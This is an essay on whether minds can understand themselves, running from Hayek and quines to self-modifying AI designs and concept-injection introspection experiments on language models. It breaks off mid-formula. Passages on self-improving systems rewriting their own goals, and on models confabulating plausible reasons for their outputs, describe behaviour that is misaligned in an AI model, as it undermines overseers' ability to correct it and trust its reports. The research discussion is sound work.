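In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter took seriously the possibility that human brains are just too weak to understand themselves. He pointed out that a giraffe's brain works on much the same principles as a human one, but a giraffe is obviously not clever enough to understand them. Human intelligence might be just below the level required, or just above it. If it is below, a cleverer creature could still understand how human brains work, and perhaps its own as well. The giraffe's ignorance comes from a weak brain and doesn't suggest that self-understanding is contradictory.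 An argument that no mind can understand itself would have to apply however clever the mind was.

### Hayek's argument from complexity

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that no brain can fully explain a brain as complex as itself. He reasoned that explaining something means classifying it, and that anything that classifies must be more complex than the things it classifies.

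Hayek measures the complexity of an object by how many classes it belongs to, and the complexity of a classifier by how many classes it can respond to differently. Suppose a machine sorts parcels by whether they are heavy, large and fragile. Three yes-or-no answers describe each parcel, but the machine has to distinguish 2³ = 8 kinds of parcel. With twenty such questions, it would have to distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

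But Hayek measures the complexity of a classifier differently from the complexity of the object it classifies. A sorting machine is also an object. If it has ten on-off switches, it can be in 1,024 different states, but ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify its state. A second machine of the same design could therefore respond differently to each state of the first. The larger number measures everything a classifier could do, and the smaller one measures what it takes to describe a single object, so comparing them doesn't show that a classifier is too complex for another of the same design to classify.

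Hayek's example of a calculating machine has a similar flaw. He says that a machine whose display only goes up to 999,999,999 can never work out how many different calculations it can perform, because the answer is too large to display. Such a machine could add about 250 million billion different pairs of numbers without exceeding its display. But that total has only 18 digits, so it would fit if the machine could show its results in two halves. The machine also wouldn't have to perform every calculation to work out how many there are.

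Hayek's conclusion is more modest than his argument suggests, because he distinguished explaining the principle from explaining the detail. Most people can learn how clocks work without being able to predict exactly how fast a particular clock will run. Physicists may know how waves form, but will probably never predict the shape of one wave at one spot on the ocean. Hayek thought that people could explain the mind in principle, which *Beyond Complexity* (2011) describes as the common reading of him, and he tried to do so in his own book. He even allowed that people who knew only the principle might build a machine that reproduced the workings of a brain and predicted what it would do.

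Elsewhere Hayek goes much further and calls the idea of a mind explaining itself a contradiction. He concludes that the sociology of knowledge, which explains people's opinions by their material circumstances, is misconceived. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a historian can explain why wheat farmers favoured a tariff without describing any farmer's brain.

He separately argues that a complete account of how the mind pictures the world would have to include a picture of that picture, then a picture of that one, and so on forever. Programmers have found a way to avoid this kind of regress.

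### A program that prints itself

A finite text cannot contain a full copy of itself as one of its parts, because the part would be shorter than the whole. Yet a program can print its own complete text without reading it from a file. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The trick also works in English:

Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

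Anyone who follows the instruction on the quoted words will write out the whole line, including the part in quotation marks. Here is a version in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The part in single quotation marks is a template for the whole program, with a gap, marked %r, where the template belongs. The final command fills the gap with the template and prints the result. (In the template, %% produces a single % sign.) The template doesn't need to contain a copy of itself, because the program uses it both as the pattern and as the text to insert.

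The mathematician John von Neumann used the same idea in the 1940s to design a machine that could reproduce. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains that his machine carries a blueprint of every part of itself except the blueprint. The machine makes two copies of the blueprint without interpreting it, then follows one copy to build a new machine and attaches the other to that machine. Living cells do something similar with DNA.

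Kleene's second recursion theorem generalises the trick. Let f be any procedure that turns the text of one program into the text of another and always finishes. The theorem guarantees that some program e behaves exactly like f(e):

φ(e) ≃ φ(f(e))

Here φ(e) is what program e computes, and ≃ means that the two programs give the same results for every input. To construct e, let d(u) be a program that runs program u on u's own text and then runs the program that u outputs. Let v be a program that turns any text u into f(d(u)), and let e be d(v). Running e first runs v on v's own text, which produces f(d(v)). Since e is d(v), this output is f(e), which e then runs.

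This means a programmer can write any program as if it already had access to its own text. For example, if f(x) is a program that simulates x for at most T steps, the theorem yields a program that simulates its own first T steps. Without the limit, the simulation of a program that never stops would never finish.

So a system can have a complete description of its own program without understanding it. A bacterium carries and copies its entire genome but understands none of it, and the Python program prints its own text in full without containing any information about what the text does.

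### Describing the rules and describing the state

Imagine a machine with a kilobyte of code and a gigabyte of memory. The code consists of the rules the machine follows, and the memory holds everything it is working on. A kilobyte is a millionth of a gigabyte, so the machine can easily store a description of its rules.

A mind with finite memory cannot store a full copy of its current state beside that state. Suppose it sets aside c bytes for the copy and uses the other r bytes for its work. The copy then has to record c + r bytes in a space of c bytes. A literal copy fits only if r is zero, which leaves no memory for work.

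Compression sometimes helps. If most of the memory is blank, a short note saying so can replace a long record. But no method of compression works for every state. A memory of n bits can be in 2ⁿ states, and there are only 2ⁿ − 1 descriptions shorter than n bits, so at least one state has no shorter description of its own. A machine therefore cannot always hold a complete description of itself and have room left for anything else. Hayek's conclusion is right here, although his argument for it is wrong.

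The machine could save its state to an outside disk, but the record would soon be out of date if the machine kept working. It could also look up any byte when it needed to. A lack of room therefore prevents the machine from viewing its whole state at once, but not from checking any given part of it.

The same distinction applies to people. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, and nobody could keep the strengths of all their own in mind. Learning the rules by which connections strengthen and weaken is a much smaller task.

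### Defying a prediction

Suppose a program receives a prediction of whether it will output 0 or 1, and then outputs the other number. Every prediction it receives will be wrong, however powerful the predictor.

By the recursion theorem, the program can obtain its own text, run the predictor on it, and do the opposite of the prediction, so nobody has to supply the prediction. Therefore, no predictor that always finishes can be right about every program. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. Rice's theorem extends the result by showing that no general method can determine, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

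An outside observer can still predict the contrary program perfectly. The observer runs the predictor, sees a 0, expects a 1 and keeps quiet. This reverses privileged access, because the outsider can hold a prediction that would become false if the program received it. Similarly, a woman in a café could decide to order tea whenever her friend said she would have coffee, and coffee whenever he said tea. Her friend, knowing this rule, could say "coffee" aloud and correctly write "tea" on a hidden napkin.

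Some predictions remain correct even after the system is told about them. If the program were told that it had a probability p of outputting 1, and then output 1 with probability 1 − p, a prediction of 50 per cent would be correct. Most systems also don't respond to predictions by doing the opposite. Experiments on whether language models can predict their own behaviour therefore require only accuracy in most ordinary cases, which is a much weaker standard than perfect foresight.

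### What the limits leave open

"Complete" self-understanding could mean several things, and different results rule out different ones. The table also includes a limit on proof. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

| Sense of "complete" | What stands in the way | What a mind could still have |
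|---|---|---|
| A full copy of its current state, held within that state | Lack of room, unless the state happens to be compressible | The rules, and access to any part of the state |
| A correct prediction of whatever it will do, available before it acts | The possibility of doing the opposite | Predictions that do not change its behaviour |
| A method for determining what any program will do | Rice's theorem | Tests and proofs for particular programs |
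| A proof that all its own proofs can be trusted | Löb's theorem | Evidence of how reliable its reasoning is |
| An explanation of how the brain produces consciousness | The limits of human concepts, if McGinn is right | Explanations of recognition, memory and choice |

None of these results prevents a mind from understanding the principles it works by, because a principle covers many states without listing them. The rules of chess fit on a page, although there are far too many possible positions for anyone to list. A player who knows the rules can explain why any legal move is legal, even if she can't predict how she will play next week.

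The principles of a mind may not be as short as the rules of chess, however. In the machine with a kilobyte of code, the code might only carry out instructions stored in the gigabyte of memory. Someone who understood the code would then know very little about why the machine behaved as it did. If human behaviour depends on billions of learned details with no simple pattern, a short account of the brain will leave out much of what people would like to know. How far those details can be summarised is an empirical question that the theorems don't settle.

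### An introspection threshold

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used these results to propose a threshold for artificial intelligence similar to one von Neumann had suggested for machines. He thought that machines below a critical level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. On Zhang and colleagues' account, a system could keep improving itself without outside help only if it started with a program that can read its own text, simulate itself for a limited time, evaluate the result and write a modified successor.

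The paper presents this threshold as a conjecture. It does prove that a self-contained program needs a stored description of itself to have "complete directed self-modification", the ability to write anything in any part of its own text. The proof considers a program that makes no changes. Its successor must be identical to it, so the program must be able to produce its entire text. But this assumes that a program modifies itself by writing out a whole new version. A program that could change one line in place would not need to reproduce the others. An ordinary program can also open the file that contains it, although Zhang and colleagues would count that as outside help.

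Another of their theorems shows that a program with the right structure can eventually turn itself into any other program. In the proof, the program runs through every possible string in order, with an evaluator that approves everything. Such a program could reach a better version of itself or a useless one, and it would not have to understand either.

The theorems are therefore about self-description, which a bacterium also has. To keep improving, a system needs some way to tell good changes from bad ones, but the paper uses Rice's theorem to show that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by evaluating only what a program does within a limited number of steps. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, would instead rewrite itself only after proving that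 a particular change is worthwhile. With either approach, a system could improve itself by understanding a few relevant facts about how it works, without understanding itself completely.

Zhang and colleagues keep these theorems separate from their claims about current language models, which they think have only fragmentary self-knowledge. One reason they give is that a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, take up far more space than the text it can process at once. This would prevent a model from reading all its weights at once, but not from examining them in parts or learning what some of them do. The paper also includes no measure of how close a system is to the threshold, so it is hard to see what observation would show that a system had crossed it.

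### Many minds and instruments

Hayek's limit applies to what a brain can explain by itself, but scientists work together and keep records. In 2024 a large collaboration published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Nobody involved could remember the whole map, but any of them could look up a neuron and see what it was connected to. No comparable map of a human brain exists, but people wouldn't need to memorize one to make or use it.

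Sharing the work helps with problems of size, and sometimes of ability, since one researcher can rely on a proof or measurement that only another could have produced. It would help less if McGinn were right, because all the researchers would form concepts in the same limited ways. It also wouldn't make every prediction safe to announce, since a person who heard the prediction could still do something else.

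A research community couldn't hold a complete record of its own current state either, for the same reason a single machine can't. But it doesn't need one to explain how a human brain works. A person who reads that explanation can learn how her own brain recognises her brother's face, even though she has never observed the process in herself.

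## What a designed mind would have that an evolved one lacks

People have to learn from scientists how their brains work, but the builders of a machine could let it inspect its own workings. They could store its program where the machine can read it, record every step of its reasoning, and let it change any part it finds faulty.

A designed mind would differ from an evolved one in four ways. It would have no older faculty, such as mindreading, that could turn inward, so it would not acquire self-understanding as a by-product. But its designer could make self-understanding one of its purposes. The designer could also give it access to its own code and internal states, and let it use what it learned to change itself, which would make knowledge of its own mechanisms worth having. All four differences are clear for a program that people write line by line, but much less clear for the neural networks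 behind today's AI, which people train.

### Early proposals

In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Marvin Minsky described what people call self-awareness as mostly a set of half-true theories about their own minds, a view close to the one Carruthers later defended. Since people know so little about themselves, Minsky saw no reason in principle why machines could not know themselves much better. Biology must have constrained the brain's wiring, whereas engineers can connect a machine's parts in almost any way they like. He also thought that machines would need some self-knowledge. For example, a robot should not begin a long project unless it knows itself well enough to be fairly sure that it will stay interested until the end.

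Minsky suggested another reason why people's self-knowledge might be poor. Someone who could observe their most basic goals might dislike and change them, and so discard what selection had built up over a very long time. This is speculative, and it assumes that people who could see their goals could also change them. But a machine that could rewrite itself would be able to change the goals it saw, so Minsky's suggestion is also a reason for caution about building one.

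In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), John McCarthy, who invented the programming language Lisp, tried to specify what a robot would need to know about itself. He considered a program conscious of itself if it has certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes. For instance, it would often have to work out that its memory does not contain the answer to a question and that it must look elsewhere. McCarthy also wanted it to keep a journal of what it had done and thought, and to observe its intentions and how it had arrived at its beliefs. Many programs already worked through a list of subgoals, but he thought they knew their goals only if they could also examine the list. In a version revised up to 2002, he wrote that no programs yet had much of this kind of consciousness.

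McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, expected self-awareness to be difficult to program with existing methods. But he thought programmers could usefully give a machine much more of it than people have, because a computer can let its program read all of its memory. One of his examples is a machine that knows it will notice if its battery runs low. If a sensor breaks, the machine could instead know that its battery might run low without its noticing. It would then know how reliable its self-knowledge is. McCarthy did not want to copy human self-awareness in full, because he regarded many aspects of it as bugs.

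Eliezer Yudkowsky went furthest in making self-understanding a purpose of the design. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a "seed AI", a system designed to improve itself, and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) adds that it would be designed to understand and modify itself. The second essay contrasts this with human evolution. People can remember a birthday party, but not how the hippocampus stored the memory, and they cannot change how they store memories. An architecture built for the purpose might let a mind know how its memories are stored and change the process.

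Yudkowsky thought evolution had missed many good designs because it cannot make several changes at once that help only in combination. The genetic code, for example, has 64 three-letter codons for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Reassigning a spare codon to a new amino acid would allow new proteins, but it would damage existing proteins wherever that codon already appeared, unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. Programmers routinely make coordinated changes. A seed AI could too, and each improvement to its intelligence might help it find the next. But Yudkowsky expected a weak system to understand only small parts of itself, so its human programmers would do most of the work at first.

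Yudkowsky also asked when a system that models itself could properly say "I". The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had reportedly said that his program Cyc knew there was a computer called Cyc but did not know that it was Cyc, much as Perry in the supermarket knew that a shopper was making a mess but not that he was that shopper. On Yudkowsky's account, the difference lies in planning. A system can only predict which method another system will use, but it can choose its own, so its belief about what it will do next can be part of deciding to do it.

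A designer may not even have to give an artificial mind the goal of understanding itself. Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves, unless something counteracts this. That is plausible if such a model would help a system reach its goals, but the system may still model itself badly.

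### Programs that could inspect themselves

In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. It applied several hundred rules of the form "if these things are true of the patient, then there is some evidence for this conclusion". A doctor could ask why a fact the program requested was needed, or how it had reached a conclusion, and MYCIN would display the relevant rules in English.

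MYCIN explained a conclusion by displaying the rules that had produced it. Its designers achieved this simply by keeping the rules in a form that the program could both follow and print. Human explanations often miss the actual cause. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, for example, credited the knit of the stockings when position had influenced them.

The limits became clear when William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule was to avoid giving tetracycline to children under eight, but it didn't include the reason, which is that the drug can permanently stain developing teeth. The doctors who helped write the rules knew this, and MYCIN could give the right advice without it. The program could therefore report every step of its reasoning but had no information about why the steps were sound. It could not have worked out when to break the rule, as a doctor might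 if the child would otherwise die.

Brian Cantwell Smith's programming language 3-Lisp, which he described in 1982, let programs inspect and change their own execution. Ordinarily, a running program has no access to the machinery that runs it. A program in 3-Lisp could stop in the middle of a calculation and obtain, as data, the expression it was working on, the current values of its variables, and a description of what remained to be done with the result. Suppose it was calculating 3 × (2 + x), with x equal to 4, and stopped when it reached x. The remaining work would be to add 2 and multiply by 3. If the program removed the multiplication from that description and resumed, it would get 6 instead of 18.

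Smith thought this link between the description and the process was essential. A program with a printed copy of its own code has a description of itself, but editing the copy doesn't change how the program runs. In 3-Lisp, the description was accurate at the moment the program stopped, and editing it changed what the program did next.

The part of a 3-Lisp program that inspects a calculation is also a program, so something has to run it, and a 3-Lisp program could inspect whatever does. In principle this produces an infinite tower, with each level running the one below. The computer avoids this regress by creating a level only when a program needs it, which works because all the levels above would do the same standard thing. Programs that print themselves also avoid a regress by not writing everything out in advance.

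But 3-Lisp supplied no knowledge of what a calculation was for or whether another method would be better, so a programmer had to decide what the program should look for and change. Later designs for software agents had the same weakness. The Procedural Reasoning System used a form of reflection to choose between plans, but its designers had hard-coded this process, and the system could not learn new models of itself (Lewis and Sarkadi, 2023, *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*).

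Michael Anderson, Don Perlis and colleagues wanted machines to notice when something had gone wrong. In one test, a simulated robot learned to find a reward in a grid of squares, and the researchers then moved the reward. An ordinary learning program took a long time to abandon the old route. The robot adapted faster when they added a monitor that compared its actual rewards with the expected ones and made the robot explore again when the two stopped matching.

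Carruthers objected that systems like this one monitor and control themselves without representing any thought as a thought. The robot's monitor compares two numbers, and nothing in it represents an expectation as an expectation. Anderson and Perlis replied that they were using a standard definition of metacognition, which requires only that one process receive information about another and control it. This is the broader sense of the word, and the dispute so far largely repeats the one about monkeys.

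They also had a better reply. Some of their other programs reason with a database of statements. If such a program finds that it contains both P and not-P, it adds a new statement:

Contra(P, ¬P, t)

This records that the two statements contradicted each other in the database at time t. The program can reason about this record and stop relying on either statement until it resolves the conflict. The record represents the program's own representations, so it is metacognition even in Carruthers's strict sense.

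The programmers gave the program this ability by building a route from its stored statements to statements about them, not by having it turn mindreading on itself. This route is much like the monitoring mechanism that Nichols and Stich propose for people. The example shows that such a mechanism can be simple, though not that people have one. It also shows that a designed system can have direct access to its own beliefs, even if Carruthers is right that no human does.

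### Access without understanding

If a patient had a complete wiring diagram of his own brain, he could look up any neuron and see what it connects to, but he would not know what any of the connections were for. He would be in much the same position as a scientist studying somebody else's brain. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a roundworm with 302 neurons, and they still cannot work out most of the worm's behaviour from it. One reason is that the diagram does not show how strong most of the connections are, or which ones excite and which inhibit.

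More complete information would not be enough either. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied methods from brain research to a simulation of an old computer chip, in which they could observe and alter every one of the 3,510 transistors. They disabled the transistors one at a time while the chip ran three video games, and found some whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong. These transistors probably did something much more basic that only that game happened to need, such as helping to add numbers, but a researcher might conclude that they were specialised for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording knew this conclusion was wrong because engineers had designed the chip and already understood it.

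Even a tiny neural network shows the gap between having the numbers and knowing what they do. Let x and y each be 0 or 1:

h₁ = max(0, x + y)

h₂ = max(0, x + y − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

These lines describe the network completely, but few people could tell at a glance what it does. Trying all four cases shows that the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The individual numbers also have no fixed meaning. Doubling both weights that lead into h₁ and halving the weight that leads out would change three numbers without changing the network's behaviour. A network with billions of weights has far too many possible inputs to try, and a system that could read all its own weights would still have to work out what they did together.

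Minsky thought the hard part of building a machine with insight into itself would be getting it to understand information about its own workings, because the programs of 1982 were too specialised to handle anything as complicated as a theory of thinking. He also thought a useful self-model would have to leave most things out, just as the head of a giant corporation relies on summaries because more detail would get in the way.

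Yudkowsky divided the understanding of code into four stages. A system at the first stage can make a program run faster without changing its method, as compilers do. At the second stage, it can recognise that two different pieces of code do the same job. At the third, it can see how a method contributes to useful thinking, and at the fourth, how the whole system produces intelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that even the second stage was beyond existing AI. Language models now routinely explain and rewrite other people's programs, so they are well past the second stage for ordinary code.

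The code that runs a language model is fairly short and mostly specifies how to multiply and add enormous arrays of numbers. The model's knowledge is in those numbers, which no programmer wrote. A model could therefore understand every line of its code and still be unable to say why it gave one answer rather than another.

### Training and natural selection

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. The designers of a neural network decide how many layers it has and what counts as an error. Training then determines the weights, and researchers have to study the finished network to find out how it works, as biologists study an animal. This raises the question of whether a trained network is closer to MYCIN or to an evolved brain.

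The usual method of training is gradient descent. The network attempts an example, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong its output is. For each weight, the computer works out how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Biologists use a similar equation, which Russell Lande published in 1979, for how the average values of traits in a population change in one generation:

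Δz̄ = Gβ

In this equation, β measures how steeply fitness rises with each trait, and G describes the heritable variation in the population. Natural selection and gradient descent both follow the local slope. But if a trait doesn't vary, its entry in G is zero and selection cannot improve it directly, however useful that would be. Gradient descent doesn't need existing variation, because it can calculate the effect of a change that hasn't yet occurred in any network.

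| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes, through random mutation and recombination | Every weight, in a calculated direction |
| What it favours | Leaving more descendants | A lower loss, which people define |
| What it judges | Whole organisms | The effect of each weight |
| What uses up resources | Extra tissue, which needs energy and time to grow | Mainly capacity that other tasks could use |
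| What it can re-use | Whatever ancestors already had | Whatever earlier training produced |

Neither natural selection nor gradient descent plans ahead. Suppose two parts are useful only together, and a and b measure how far each has developed, from 0 to 1. If performance is 3ab − a − b, it is 0 with neither part, −1 with one complete part, and 1 with both. Starting from zero, a small increase in either part lowers performance, so both processes would tend to stay there. A designer who understood the formula would install both parts. Yudkowsky's point about evolution therefore applies to training too, although a network with billions of weights may offer ways around an obstacle that would stop a simpler system.

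Also, neither evolution nor training favors useless knowledge. Training puts no pressure on a network to represent how it reaches its answers if doing so would not reduce the loss. For the same reason, our ancestors never evolved an understanding of the chemistry of memory. Minsky's prediction in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1968) suits such networks well. He wrote that nobody should be surprised if intelligent machines turned out to be as confused as people about mind, consciousness and free will.

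Carruthers's argument that an inner channel would need extra energy applies less well to artificial networks. A network's designers usually fix its size before training, and a standard network does the same amount of arithmetic whatever its weights are. A connection that carries information about the network's own decisions therefore uses no extra energy. It may take up capacity that would be more useful elsewhere, but even a very small benefit could be enough for training to produce the connection.

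The comparison between gradient descent and natural selection fails in a more basic way. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, far too few to specify the strength of every connection in the brain, so selection produced a brain that learns. Gradient descent sets a network's weights directly, so it does work that is split between evolution and learning in people. A trained network may therefore resemble a fluent reader more than an evolved species. Fluent readers have learned detailed statistics about spelling from practice but cannot state them.

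Researchers also have far more control over training than over evolution. They can save a copy of the network at every stage and see the order in which its abilities appeared, which they have to guess for evolved minds because minds leave no fossils. They can also go back to an earlier copy and train it differently, or remove a part and see what stops working.

### What remains of the contrast

Developers usually train a language model to predict human writing before they train it for anything else, and much of that writing describes what people think and want. If the model learns to model the writers, it could later apply that ability to itself, as people did according to the mindreading-first account.

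Being able to change itself also gives such a system less reason to understand itself. A seed AI would have to understand its code to improve it. But an AI that wanted a better successor could collect more examples and run gradient descent again without knowing what any of the weights did, just as an athlete can build muscle without knowing how muscle grows. Yudkowsky considered a similar case in 2001, when he listed "self-opaque neural nets" among the assumptions that would make an AI easier to keep friendly, because a system that cannot read its own goals is less able to rewrite them. He advised designers not to rely on that assumption.

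The advantage that holds up best is that a designer can choose the mind's purpose. The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, the collection for which Yudkowsky wrote his 2002 essay, includes "a reasonable degree of self-understanding" in its description of the systems its contributors hoped to build. People who train a network can reward self-understanding if they can tell good self-knowledge from bad.

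This is easy for some state knowledge. Suppose a network gives an answer and a probability p that the answer is right, and the loss is (1 − p)² if it is right and p² if it is wrong. If answers of a certain kind are right 70 per cent of the time, a network that gives them all a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Giving them 0.7 reduces the average loss to 0.21, the lowest possible if the network can't tell which of them are right. Training can therefore make the network's probabilities more accurate even if nobody knows how it computes them.

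Knowledge of mechanism is harder to reward, because whoever grades an explanation has to know how the network reached its answer. MYCIN's designers knew how it reached its answers because they had written the rules, but the designers of a trained network have to find out. If they reward whichever explanations sound right, they may train the network to give plausible reasons, as the shoppers did when they explained their choice of stockings.

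## Whether self-report in language models is a by-product of other training

Developers seldom reward a language model for describing its own internal activity, but some models can describe a little of it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, altered the internal activity of several of Anthropic's Claude models and found that they sometimes detected the change. Their training had not included such alterations, so if the ability is real, it must have come from training for something else.

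Asking a model what it is thinking cannot show whether it can detect its own internal states. Models learn from text in which people often describe their thoughts, so they can produce convincing descriptions without drawing on those states. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, therefore inserted a known "thought" into a model and checked whether its report changed.

### Concept injection

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. To find a pattern that stands for bread, Lindsey recorded the activations at one layer when the model was about to answer "Tell me about bread." He then subtracted the average for many other words, which removed whatever all such requests have in common:

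v = a(bread) − average a(other words)

Next he started a conversation that had nothing to do with bread. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activity and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials he added the pattern to the model's activations, h, while it read the question and answered:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the injection. He added nothing on control trials. The question was the same on both kinds of trial, so nobody could have told the trials apart by reading it.

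Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. They detected the injection and named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was at the most effective strength and at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 control trials, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect anything. The models usually failed to detect weak injections, while very strong ones made them incoherent or led them to report things that weren't there, such as a speck of dust.

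Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the injected word. In one failure, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, began to describe its mental state, wrote "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and then reported finding the injected thought. It had learned about its state from its own words, much as Carruthers thinks people do when they say "1066, I believe".

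This rule reflects one of Lindsey's four criteria for introspection. A report has to be accurate, and it has to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The state also has to influence the report internally, not through words the model has already produced. Finally, the report has to come from a representation of the state. If an injection makes a model complete "I am thinking about" with "love", the model may have had an impulse to write that word without representing the impulse. Answering "yes" to "Do you detect an injected thought?" seems to require more, because the injected pattern represents love and has no obvious connection with "yes". Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence for the last criterion and accepts that he has not shown directly that the models meet it.

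A simpler explanation is that injections make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and it did not say yes more often. But small models can fail this test. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that injections made a model with 8 billion weights more likely to say yes by almost exactly the same amount whatever the question.

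### What the ability might have been for

Lindsey writes that the mechanism "must have developed for some other functional purpose", and suggests several possibilities. One is a general anomaly detector, which would respond when activations differ from what is normal for the context. It would have to be fairly sophisticated, because normal activations depend on the text.

Self-report could also be a by-product of learning to predict text. A model can predict better if it keeps track of how surprising the text has been so far, which it can do by comparing each word with the prediction it made just before. In a conversation, the model's prediction of its own next word is close to an intention, because the model usually writes what it predicts.

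Lindsey found evidence of such a comparison. He showed a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in "bread" as the model's answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that it was an accident. But if he had injected the pattern for bread into its activations before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say that it had meant it. Injecting the pattern for an unrelated word did not have this effect, and neither did injecting the bread pattern after the word appeared. The model therefore seems to check an answer against its earlier activity instead of only judging whether the word suits the sentence.

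The model also made up reasons for having thought of bread, like the people who explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. So in the same experiment, the model both drew on its own past state and confabulated about it.

Lindsey's third suggestion is a machine version of the mindreading-first account. He suggests that a model learns to represent the thoughts of characters in its training text and later uses the same ability to report the "thoughts" of the assistant it plays. He offers this to explain how models can report an injected word while accurately copying out the sentence they were reading, but not to explain how they notice injections.

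He suspects that several narrow mechanisms are involved rather than one general ability to look inward. Opus 4.1 misreported its intentions most often when he injected the word slightly over halfway through the model. Injecting it at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no such effect.

### Which training produces it

Anthropic does not publish the intermediate stages of its models, but some developers do. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used these stages to find out when the ability to detect injected thoughts appears. The base version of Google's Gemma 3, which had only learned to predict text, did not have it. It claimed to detect a thought on about 40 per cent of injection trials, but also on 42 per cent of control trials, where nothing was injected. The finished version detected 39 per cent of injections at the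 best layer and raised no false alarms.

The researchers then tested each published stage of OLMo, an open model. After learning to predict text, it had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. It still raised more false alarms than correct ones. The ability appeared at the next stage, direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. The loss for each pair is

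L = −log σ(β(Δ_better − Δ_worse))

where Δ is how much the logarithm of an answer's probability has risen since this stage began, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. To reduce this loss, the model must favour the better answer over the worse one. Raising the probability of both equally would achieve nothing.

To check that the contrast was responsible, Macar and colleagues trained copies of OLMo themselves on 5,000 pairs of answers.

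| Training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate (percentage points) | Injections both detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| Preference training directly on the base model | +8.4 | 2.4% |
| Preference training, shuffled | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| Imitating the better answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| Preference training, reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |

False alarms matter because a detection rate alone can mislead. The model that only imitated good answers detected and named 4.6 per cent of injections, but it reported detecting thoughts more often when there were none.

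Training on any one type of data produced some ability to detect injections, and leaving out any one type did not remove it. This is good evidence that the ability is a by-product, because it emerged from training that rewarded better answers to many kinds of questions. Macar and colleagues did not find out why. Most of the improvement between the base and finished versions of Gemma was in correctly saying no, so learning to reject worse answers may have made the model less ready to say yes without evidence.

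A base model can do better on a different test. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo nine numbered sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked which sentence had been altered. The base model was right 89.6 per cent of the time when the change was made at the first layer, and 37.7 per cent when it was made six layers later. Guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time. The changes were four times the size of typical activations, and the model did not have to decide whether any sentence had been altered. But the result shows that some reporting on altered activations can develop without preference training.

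Rubin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations. Early in training, the classifier was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model itself was still guessing. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2 per cent of the time. Information about the disturbance therefore spreads through the network because of how its parts are connected, and the model only has to be trained to use it. Carruthers argued that an inner channel would be unlikely to evolve without some benefit of its own. This kind of network has a channel of sorts before any training, although a signal that spreads without added machinery in a computer might require energy and tissue in a brain.

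### How a model notices an injection

In the finished version of Gemma, Macar and colleagues traced detection to a two-stage circuit. The first stage, soon after the layer where they injected the concept, is a very large number of features, or patterns of activity, that they call "evidence carriers". Each responds to a disturbance in a particular direction, and responds more strongly when the disturbance is larger. Later layers contain "gates", which promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no disturbance. The evidence carriers suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes".

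A toy version shows why it needs both stages. Let x be the size of a push along one direction, which can be positive or negative:

c₁ = max(0, x)

c₂ = max(0, −x)

gate = max(0, 1 − c₁ − c₂)

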